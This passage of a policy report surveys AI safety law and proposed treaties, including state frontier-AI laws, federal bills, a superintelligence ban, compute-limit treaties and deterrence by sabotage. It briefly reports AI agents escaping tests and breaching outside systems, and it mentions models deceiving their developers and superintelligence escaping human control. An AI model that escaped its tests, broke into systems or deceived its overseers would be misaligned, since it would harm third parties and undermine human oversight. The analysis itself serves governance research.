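Neither ladder limits how capable a model may be. Most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. It lists four risks they must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Developers then define their own capability-based risk tiers and decide which safeguards each tier needs. The EU's rules therefore include something like a level-by-response matrix, but leave companies to decide most of its contents.

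The duties also apply mainly when a developer puts a model on the European market. An American company that used a powerful model only for its own research could remain largely outside the Act, even though theft and sabotage are possible before any release.

### Rules in countries without a frontier developer

Whether the EU's rules affect models elsewhere is disputed. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes two views. The first is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full documentation, because paperwork is cheap compared with training. The second is that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and making a different version for each market would cost too much. The second view is more convincing for protecting the weights from theft, which can't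 be done in Europe alone, than for filters, which a developer can switch off elsewhere.

Schwab and colleagues surveyed what the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions had enacted or drafted by the end of July 2026. They call these "middle powers", meaning places that matter to the AI market but have no developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. France and Canada qualify because Mistral's and Cohere's models fall below that threshold. The survey covered provisions for risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting.

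Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of those areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to evaluate their models.

The absence of any duty to evaluate matters most for the matrix. Outside the EU, it leaves these jurisdictions with no legal means of finding out which row a model belongs in unless its developer tells them. The 22% figure is a poor measure of how strict the law is, because it counts a minor reporting rule and a sweeping ban as one provision each.

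Their prohibitions also target uses of AI nearly four times as often as capabilities. A ban on a use can punish someone who attacks a hospital with AI, but only after the attack. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can close many of these gaps without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to prohibit.

The critic Anton Leicht thinks that because middle powers can't constrain developers in the United States, they should concentrate on how people use AI. Middle powers mostly do this already. Kenya and Nigeria are exceptions, with drafts that contain some of the survey's most demanding duties for developers.

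### California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal law of this kind, but three states have passed laws on the most powerful models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Only California's has taken effect.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Illinois's SB 315 |
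|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Developers with the main duties | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on new models, protect whistleblowers | Register with the state, publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework, and have an independent audit every year from 2028 |
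| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |

The Illinois law is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has already opened registration.

The revenue test spares small companies most of the compliance work. In California, a start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations would still have to report incidents, but it would not have to publish a framework. Revenue indicates whether a developer can afford to comply, but a small company's model could be just as dangerous as a larger company's.

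California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation. New York's limit is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01% of revenue, whereas the EU could fine it up to 3%, or $300 million. A state fine is therefore unlikely to stop a large developer from releasing a valuable model, though the publicity might hurt the company more than the fine.

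The American Enterprise Institute's report argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A state can hold a company to its own promises without predicting which safeguards next year's models will need. But the company can change those promises. When Anthropic removed the automatic pause from its policy in February 2026, California could require it to publish and explain the change, but not to keep the pause. Illinois's audits will let outsiders check whether companies follow their frameworks, but won't necessarily make a weak framework stronger.

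California's definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, although a company must separately report a model that deceives it in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If an agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's network without hurting anyone, the developer might not have to tell the state. The EU's code of practice calls for developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if no one is injured.

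Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the California and EU rules, which found that neither requires developers to report near misses or combines related incidents that are each too small to count alone. A regulator might therefore miss a series of warnings until a serious incident occurred.

### What the federal bills would let government block

Republicans and Democrats in Congress initially looked for a single national standard. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override several state laws, including three on frontier developers. The draft's part on frontier AI became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

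*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in how far that power extends. None would override stronger state laws.

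| Bill | What government could block | Who would test the models |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | The release of any advanced model that has not received approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | The release of dangerous models, capability growth above a set rate, and AI development without enough human oversight | Government evaluators inside the companies |

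The MONITOR Act would have required OpenAI to get approval before releasing Astra in November, while the SAFE AI Act would have required government testing before OpenAI used the model internally. OpenAI began to worry about the model at that stage, in August.

The SAFE AI Act would also allow the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to limit how fast capabilities grow, or the resources a developer puts into building a model. Hashim and colleagues think these limits could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. The regulator could require a developer to stop when its models improved faster than a set rate. Unlike most proposals in the matrix, this wouldn't require the regulator to decide whether a model was general or superintelligent, but somebody would still have to choose a measure of improvement that companies couldn't easily manipulate.

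A developer would also be liable for unintended actions its models took against third parties. When an escaped agent attacked a company's network, the company could presumably seek compensation even if the developer had not meant the agent to leave the test. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) cites such break-ins as a reason for the bill.

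The SAFE AI Act has a serious timing problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the act would not take effect for 18 months. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times in that time. A horizon of 27 hours would grow to 27 × 2⁵ = 864 hours, or roughly five months of full-time human work. The government would then be writing rules for models far more capable than those legislators had seen when they voted.

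None of the three is law. Eleven other or earlier AI bills left committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress, but President Trump, who called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" in September, can veto what they pass.

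The White House has taken some steps without new legislation. Leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on model safety with Trump on 29 September. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, and that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to releases. That informal approach may already restrain companies more than state law does, but a president can drop it much more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

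### Superintelligence as a legal category

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and require approval before anyone deployed an advanced system.

The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two ways for a system to count as superintelligent:

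- it has, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" in many different kinds of work;
- it is able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The word "match" makes the first definition much broader than the usual one, because most other schemes would call a system that only equals people an AGI. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, describes the target as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", which leaves out systems that only equal it. The summary also doesn't specify which humans it means. GPT-6.2 Astra might already be illegal if the comparison is with the median adult, but it almost certainly wouldn't be if the comparison is with the best human in every field.

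The vagueness is more serious in this bill than in a plan for audits, because an individual could go to prison for up to 20 years and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", presumably dissolution. American courts can strike down a criminal law if it doesn't tell ordinary people what it forbids, so the sponsors would probably need a test that a developer could apply before training.

The bill also covers systems with listed "precursor" traits, meant to catch a superintelligence before it is complete. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has these traits. The evidence for this is fairly strong. The sponsors' summary gives unauthorised cyberattacks as an example of a dangerous capability, and AI companies disclosed in September that their agents had breached outside systems,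 including government websites, during tests.

According to the sponsors' summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from frontier systems, and the destruction only of superintelligence. An existing model with one dangerous capability might therefore survive in a modified form. This doesn't help a model that meets the main definition by matching human performance at many tasks, since people buy it for that ability. According to Reason, Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

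Sanders told the Associated Press that the worry was an AI smarter than people that "could act independently of human control". A definition based on independence would be closer to Glenn's idea of superintelligence and would not cover most current products. It would also be harder to enforce, because a regulator might learn that a system was independent only after people had lost control of it. A definition based on precursor traits would avoid that delay, but it would also cover systems that may never become superintelligent.

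Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long called for AI regulation, supports a new agency and can accept a temporary pause, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) he opposes a permanent ban that applies in only one country. Some people in the industry support the ban. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, told the sponsors that it would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", which stops short of endorsing the permanent ban in the bill.

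Two other American bills would have the government study superintelligence before regulating it. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* describes a Senate proposal under which the Department of Energy would assess whether AI could reach superintelligence. The department would then have to recommend a system of federal oversight within 360 days, and could even consider nationalisation. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how well AI systems develop their successors. Both bills would produce evidence needed to support a ban, but neither would stop companies from continuing development in the meantime.

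In September 2026, the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Such bills rarely become law without the government's support.

### Law by level

The rules are most complete for general models, at least in the EU and a few American states. For narrow AI, the law depends heavily on what the system is used for. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration regulates tumour-detection software as a medical device, and New York City requires a bias audit for some hiring software.

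| Level | Binding law | Bills |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent | None that names it | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US; Sobel's bill in the UK |
| General | EU duties for general-purpose models; SB 53 in California; laws in New York and Illinois from 2027 | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts |
| Narrow, in a sensitive use | EU bans on certain uses, with high-risk duties from December 2027; American rules for particular sectors | Not the focus of the main federal bills |
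| Narrow, with a dangerous skill | No duty to test the toxin designer under the EU or state AI laws above | Not the focus of the main federal bills |

Under existing laws, a company that trained a superintelligence with more than 10²⁶ operations and sold it in Europe and California would have to test the system, publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The same duties already apply to today's largest models. No law in the table requires the company to show, before training ends, that people could still control the system.

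## International controls at each level

A national law applies only to companies that operate or sell in that country. This limit matters more when harm can cross borders, so most matrices pair narrow systems with shared international principles and superintelligent systems with treaties.

For narrow AI, states can mostly settle for common standards, such as those from the joint AI committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. A faulty tumour detector, for example, harms patients in the hospitals that use it, so a country that tests such software properly protects its own patients, whatever its neighbours do.

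General systems can do harm across borders. A criminal in one country can use a model from a second to attack a hospital in a third. States that ensure their models have working safeguards still reduce the total harm, because attackers then have fewer or weaker tools.

If a superintelligent system can escape control and overpower everyone, a single failure anywhere could leave people in the most careful state no safer than people in the least careful one. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

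### The chance that every state complies

Suppose that ten states could build a superintelligence and have agreed not to. Each keeps its promise with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that all ten comply is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If ten states each have a 95% chance of complying with an agreement, independently of one another, there is about a 40% chance that at least one breaks it. For there to be a 95% chance that all ten comply, each state would have to comply with probability 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.995, failing only one time in 200 instead of one in 20.

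The figure of 0.95 is invented, and it is doubtful that the states would act independently. The chance that all ten complied would be 0.95 if they always complied or cheated together, but only 0.50 if no two ever cheated at once. It is probably above 0.60, because one state's cheating gives the others a reason to cheat too.

The risk of an uncaught violation would fall if fewer states could build the system or if inspectors caught more violations in time. If only two states could build it, the chance that both complied would be 0.95² ≈ 0.90. If ten states could build it but inspectors caught half of all violations in time, the chance of no uncaught violation would rise to 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.78. Most of the proposals below are meant to achieve one or both of these changes by controlling the chips that a developer needs and checking how people use them.

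| Proposal | Level | Trigger | Main obligation | How states check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN framework convention | AGI | Risk tiers and red lines, not yet written | National licences, with stronger international measures in higher tiers | Certification, and an observatory that gives early warnings |
| Conditional treaty | General | A compute threshold | Audits, and a pause if the risk is unacceptable | Tests by public institutes, tracking of chips, inspections |
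| Draft superintelligence agreement | Superintelligence, and AGI that could build it | More than 10²⁴ operations in training | No training above the limit, and no research that would get around it | Inspectors in data centres, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Superintelligence | A project that threatens rivals' survival | None in law; states hold back for fear of attack | Espionage, and perhaps inspections |

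### Glenn's plan for the United Nations

Glenn wants the UN General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI. The session would consider an observatory to track research, an international system for certifying AGI, a framework convention, and a feasibility study for a UN agency.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets broad duties and leaves the details to later agreements, called protocols. Glenn's version would sort AGI into risk tiers. States would respond to the lower tiers with shared standards and licensing, and to the higher ones with joint research facilities. But nobody has written the tiers, so governments don't yet have criteria for deciding which response applies. Certification would require inspectors to verify that an AGI is aligned with human values and doesn't deceive people, but no existing test can establish either.

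Critics call these international controls premature. They want to know where existing UN agencies fall short before anyone creates a new one, and they worry that early rules would block useful innovations. Glenn replies that international agreements take years to design and adopt, and that nothing is slowing the companies in the meantime. If governments wait, AGI may already have spread across the internet by the time rules are in place.

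That is a good argument for starting early, but a weaker one for a framework convention. Glenn's example of fatal delay is global warming, a danger governments have known about for decades and still have no system to reverse, even though they have had a framework convention on climate change since the 1990s. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reports a possible remedy from the legal scholars José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, who would list the protocols in the convention, with a timeline for negotiating each one.

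Glenn also accepts that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model for a UN agency on AGI, is an imperfect fit. AGI could rewrite its own code, while uranium can't redesign itself and reacts in ways physicists understand.

### A treaty with a conditional pause

*International Agreements on AI Safety* proposes a conditional treaty that would let development continue unless auditors found a reason to stop it. Government AI safety institutes, such as AISI in the UK, would test every model above a compute threshold during training, with access to its internal workings. Accredited private firms would audit the developer's security and management. If an institute judged the risk unacceptable, the state would have to make the developer pause. The treaty would cover military and civilian models, and would need the United States and China to join.

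The institutes would also choose the threshold, which won't be easy. Thresholds in other treaty proposals range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a 10,000-fold difference. Some proposals add further limits. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty, for example, would reserve models above 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory and ban all models above 2.5 × 10²⁵. The conditional treaty has no exemption for such a laboratory.

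To find developers who hadn't declared their models, governments would track chip shipments through customs and financial records. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much computation each one used. Governments could also look for data centres by satellite, monitor electricity use and send inspectors. The review rates customs and financial records as the most feasible method and monitoring devices inside the chips as the least feasible.

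The main objection is that no test can prove safety. AISI has said that its own evaluations can't certify that a model is safe. The treaty addresses this by combining several kinds of evidence. A developer with a reassuring test result could still fail on security, and an institute could demand a safety case, which puts the burden of proof on the company. This helps, but someone would still have to decide what counts as "unacceptable".

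Enforcement is also a problem. An institute may get full access only to models from its own country, because outsiders lack the security clearance. States would then have to trust each other's results, and each would be responsible for pausing its own companies. An American institute might have to decide whether to halt an American company while a Chinese rival continued.

### The draft agreement on superintelligence

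In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty for a halt that could last decades. The treaty would limit training compute, although they would have preferred to limit what models can do.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing, and the developer may use only approved methods |
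| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

The ban starts at a thousandth of the Future of Life Institute's cap. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the ban's threshold. People could keep using those models, but any further training could use at most 10²³ operations. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses it considered safe, so a narrow system could sometimes exceed a limit that still applied to general ones.

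Within 120 days, states would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, into facilities open to inspection. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. At a realistic speed, an undeclared cluster of 16 chips, the largest allowed, would need about a week to reach the monitored range at 10²² operations and about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴.

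Larger hidden clusters are more worrying. Intelligence services can probably find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000, and think that fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult to find. At the same speed, 1,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days but would need about 32 years to reach 10²⁷. A state that hid one such cluster could therefore break the rule without approaching the scale of the largest training runs.

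That comparison holds only if training methods stop improving. The compute needed for a given ability has fallen each year to about a third of the previous year's level. If this continued, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to one chip in about two and a half years, because 3^2.5 ≈ 16. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training and better AI chips, while allowing work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

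Inspectors could check how people use the declared chips by measuring power use, installing cameras, and repeating some of the declared work to see whether the results match. Training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing finished models to run. To find secret projects, states would interview researchers, offer asylum to whistleblowers and use their own spies.

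A state that suspects a hidden site could also ask for a challenge inspection, which the host would have to allow within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the data the technical body collects and letting them run their own investigations.

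In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue against a moratorium because armed forces want the very abilities that would trigger a halt, and because without verification each side would assume the other was cheating. The draft answers the objection about verification in great detail, but it concedes that governments don't yet want such a treaty. It proposes starting with transparency measures and adding the harder ones later, and it predicts that leaders will act once they understand the risk. That prediction is a guess about politics and is much less certain than the calculations about chips.

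The draft has also become dated. It mainly controls training, because the models of 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to building their successors. Scher and colleagues warned that once models could automate a substantial part of AI research, an agreement would also have to control their use, which is more intrusive. If Anthropic was right when it said in November 2026 that it had crossed its threshold for AI that speeds up research, a ban on new training runs would leave the most important models in use.

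### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* bases international control on the threat of sabotage instead of a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state racing to build a superintelligence would endanger every other state if it lost control of the system, and could dominate them if it kept control. Its rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage the project first. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes relations between the leading powers.

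A rival could respond in steps, each more serious than the last:

1. Spy on the developer's staff and messages.
2. Secretly damage the training run, so that the finished model disappoints.
3. Openly attack the data centre or its power supply with a cyberattack.
4. Attack the data centre physically.
5. Threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A state can't easily protect itself by building underground. Construction could take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it opened.

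The obvious danger is escalation. A state might bomb a data centre that only ran a shopping assistant, or mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on what each step means, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that rivals can tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. An AI could carry out the inspections and report only whether each site complied, which would protect commercial and military secrets.

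These measures would make the threat safer, but they don't settle when a state should carry it out. A model improves gradually inside a building, unlike a missile launch, which is a single event that satellites can see. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining escalation thresholds among the problems with no purely technical fix. They also point out that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which gives saboteurs cover. But a developer whose run failed because of an ordinary bug might then suspect an attack and retaliate.

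The two proposals for superintelligence overlap, and differ mostly in whether the agreement or the threat has to come first. Scher and colleagues also allow cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort, even against states that never signed, and their treaty's members would promise not to retaliate. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want the standoff to last for decades, and expect the fear of sabotage to push states towards verification.

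### What exists in late 2026

No international agreement in force comes close to any of these controls. The newest is Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration of 9 November. The text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) states that frontier models transcend national borders and that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

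*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed the call, among them France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. They promised mechanisms for shutting systems down, outside testing "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limit on risk, and CeSIA complained that the text is too weak. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reports that participants in earlier talks in Paris backed independent public assessments of advanced models, which looks stronger than the call's commitment on testing.

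The larger weakness is that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. The shared alerts could still be useful, since a company that learns of an attack on a competitor can check its own systems. But a declaration without the two leading AI powers can't do much about the top row of the matrix.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reported. His request resembles Glenn's plan. A year is very short for a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing START, their 1991 nuclear arms treaty. Governments could probably agree on broad principles by late 2027, but a working system of inspections is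 much less likely.

Export controls have had more practical effect. They are national laws, but they can limit what developers in other countries are able to build. Scher and colleagues explain that this is possible because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. The United States restricts sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to dozens of countries without needing their agreement.

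In the earlier calculation, export controls reduce the number of states that could build a dangerous system. But they don't restrain the state that imposes them, and smugglers evade them. PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026) reported that Huang, whose company designs most AI chips, now believes that smugglers are moving computers containing these chips. Hendrycks and colleagues would require chips to report their location, which would make smuggling easier to detect.

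China is preparing its own AI export controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes an October draft covering 23 AI technologies. The draft exempts technology that is already public and doesn't restrict access through websites or apps, so it would do little to keep a dangerous ability from spreading.

Under the draft superintelligence agreement, members could normally buy AI chips from one another, while sales to other states would normally be refused. This would give a country that wanted chips a reason to join, which it doesn't have when export controls simply exclude it.

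### Whether treaties achieve their aims

The broadest evidence on treaties is discouraging. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched for every study that had quantified a treaty's effects. According to Hoffman's account on the Democracy Without Borders website, they went through 24,096 records from 11 databases and found 224 such studies. They then combined the results of the 82 better ones.

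Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, shipping and security mostly did not. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman advise governments that enforcement mechanisms could make treaties in the less successful fields more effective.

This finding is an average over very different agreements, and it is probably least informative about those most like an AI treaty. Researchers can compare trade between countries that did and didn't sign an agreement, but they can't observe how the Cold War would have gone without a treaty on nuclear weapons. States also choose what to sign, so a treaty may look successful because its members would have behaved well anyway, or unsuccessful because it dealt with a harder problem. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that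 the Paris Call is effective, since it neither regulates trade nor has any means of enforcement.

Some researchers want to repeat the success of trade treaties with AI. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify whether each state enforces common AI standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This approach is promising for regulating companies that want foreign customers, but it would be much weaker against a government that wanted a superintelligence for military reasons and didn't plan to sell it. Trade treaties also work partly because their members want the trade, which isn't true of every treaty that uses trade restrictions as a punishment.

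*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) presents case studies of five agreements on technologies with both peaceful and military uses. The case studies show how such agreements can fail.

| Agreement | How states check compliance | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear non-proliferation, through the IAEA | Inspections, with reports to the UN Security Council | Iran ran a secret programme until an opposition group exposed it in 2002 |
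| START treaties between the US and Russia | Inspections, satellites and exchanges of data | Russia halted inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Routine and challenge inspections | Syria used chemical weapons and did not comply with inspections |
| Wassenaar Arrangement on exports of arms and dual-use goods | Shared information; decisions by consensus | Other states accuse Russia of blocking updates to the control lists |
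| Biological Weapons Convention | No formal inspections | The Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it |

Wasil and colleagues' first lesson is that verification is essential, and their clearest evidence is the biological convention. But inspections aren't enough by themselves. In both the Iranian and the Soviet cases, insiders revealed what the official system had missed. This supports the draft superintelligence agreement's offer of asylum and protection to whistleblowers, which might matter more than its cameras.

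The same draft's executive council could face the problem seen in the Wassenaar case. When every decision needs consensus, one member can stop the rules from keeping up with technology. The draft reduces this risk by letting the head of its technical body change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Detection also doesn't guarantee a response. The IAEA can only report a violation, and the Security Council decides what to do. Sanctions and negotiations with Iran led to a 2015 deal that limited its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits at first, then gradually stopped. A new government in Washington or Beijing could likewise abandon a future AI agreement between the two countries.

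AI chips resemble nuclear material in ways that could help inspectors. They are physical objects that few companies can make, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Inspectors could count chips much as they count containers of uranium. But a finished model is a file that a thief can copy without removing the original, so an inspector who finds every chip may still not know where every copy is. The computing power needed to train a model of a given capability also falls to a third each year, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. An AI treaty would therefore have to keep revising its limits or suppress the research that makes them obsolete.

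A single failure may also do much more harm with superintelligence than with general AI. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty has 191 members, and most people who study it credit it with keeping the number of nuclear states low. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built weapons anyway, and the world has survived. By that standard, a treaty on general AI could fail several times and still be well worth having. Scher and colleagues think a treaty on superintelligence would have to work without a single failure, which no agreement in the table has done.

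## How the choice of controls is supported

Research on treaties at least measures what happened after states signed them. For most other cells of the matrix, the main evidence is that experts approve of the control. Surveys by several teams show more clearly which measures experts favor than which level of AI each measure suits.

### The Millennium Project's panels

Glenn's proposals draw on a study by the Millennium Project. In the first phase, in 2023, the project collected the views of 55 experts and public figures on 22 questions, such as how to achieve alignment and how to enforce a treaty. The 55 included Geoffrey Hinton, Elon Musk and Eliezer Yudkowsky.

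In the first phase, researchers interviewed about 25 people and "documented" another 30, according to the Millennium Project's *AGI Global Governance Study* (2023). Some participants sent written answers, and everyone could skip questions, according to *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (Heinonen and Pättikangas, 2023). The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023) lists Sam Altman as taking part "via YouTube and OpenAI Blog". A press release from the Millennium Project (2026) described all of this as interviews with 55 leading thinkers. The first phase is a useful collection of ideas, but it can't show what share of the 55 supported any particular control.

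The project's staff then drew up 41 possible rules for AGI and five models of global governance, and a larger panel rated them online in November and December 2023. Participants could read one another's comments and revise their answers until the deadline. This method, a Real-Time Delphi, lets people learn from each other but makes their answers less independent.

The project has published several figures for the size of this panel. The full report, the Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), explains most of the differences: 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 answered at least one question. The 335 in the Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) is close to the number who signed in, so it apparently includes people who only read the questions. The 299 in the Millennium Project's *State of the Future* is probably a misprint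 for 229, the number in Glenn's biography on Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board* page. The publisher's description of Glenn (2025), *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives 47 countries instead of 65, and 47 is the number of countries in the full report's list of participants.

The panel was broad by design and included futurists, diplomats and lawyers as well as AI researchers. About 3% came from Africa, and 76% of those who gave their gender were men. No participant is listed as working at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

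More than half the panel gave 21 of the 41 rules a score of 9 or 10 out of 10. These are some of the highest and lowest results:

| Possible rule for non-military AGI | Share giving it 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable the off-switch that humans control | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
| People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules | 70% |
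| An AGI respects Asimov's three laws of robotics | 60% |
| The developer proves safety before the UN certifies a licence | 57% |
| Authorities can cut off chips and electricity to serious repeat offenders | 38% |
| Software inside the AGI allows continuous audits | 29% |
| A UN agency learns from how weapons treaties check compliance | 28% |

The panel's support for Asimov's laws is a reason to be cautious about the whole exercise. The laws come from science fiction, and one participant objected that Asimov repeatedly showed how they fail. Yet they scored more than twice as high as the rule to learn from the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Some participants may have scored that rule low because they thought the treaties had worked badly, but that would be a reason to study them. The project still recommended the two lowest-scoring rules in the table, so its recommendations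 do not simply follow the panel's scores.

Wording also seems to matter. A rule that an AGI cannot turn its own or another AGI's power switch on or off got 66%, nine points less than the very similar rule at the top of the table.

### A weak vote for separate rows

The panel was less enthusiastic about the five models of global governance. Between 179 and 190 people rated how effective each would be.

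| Model | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, helped by narrow AI systems that check AGI | 51% | 19% |
| A UN agency for AGI that shares some work with existing agencies | 47% | 25% |
| Decentralised development of an AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful AI chips kept in a few centres under international supervision | 42% | 36% |
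| A UN agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI | 41% | 26% |

The order means little, because chance alone could shift each percentage by about seven points in a random sample of this size, and this sample was not random. The project also left out the most discussed model, an agency like the IAEA, after judging it "likely to be too static to manage AGI".

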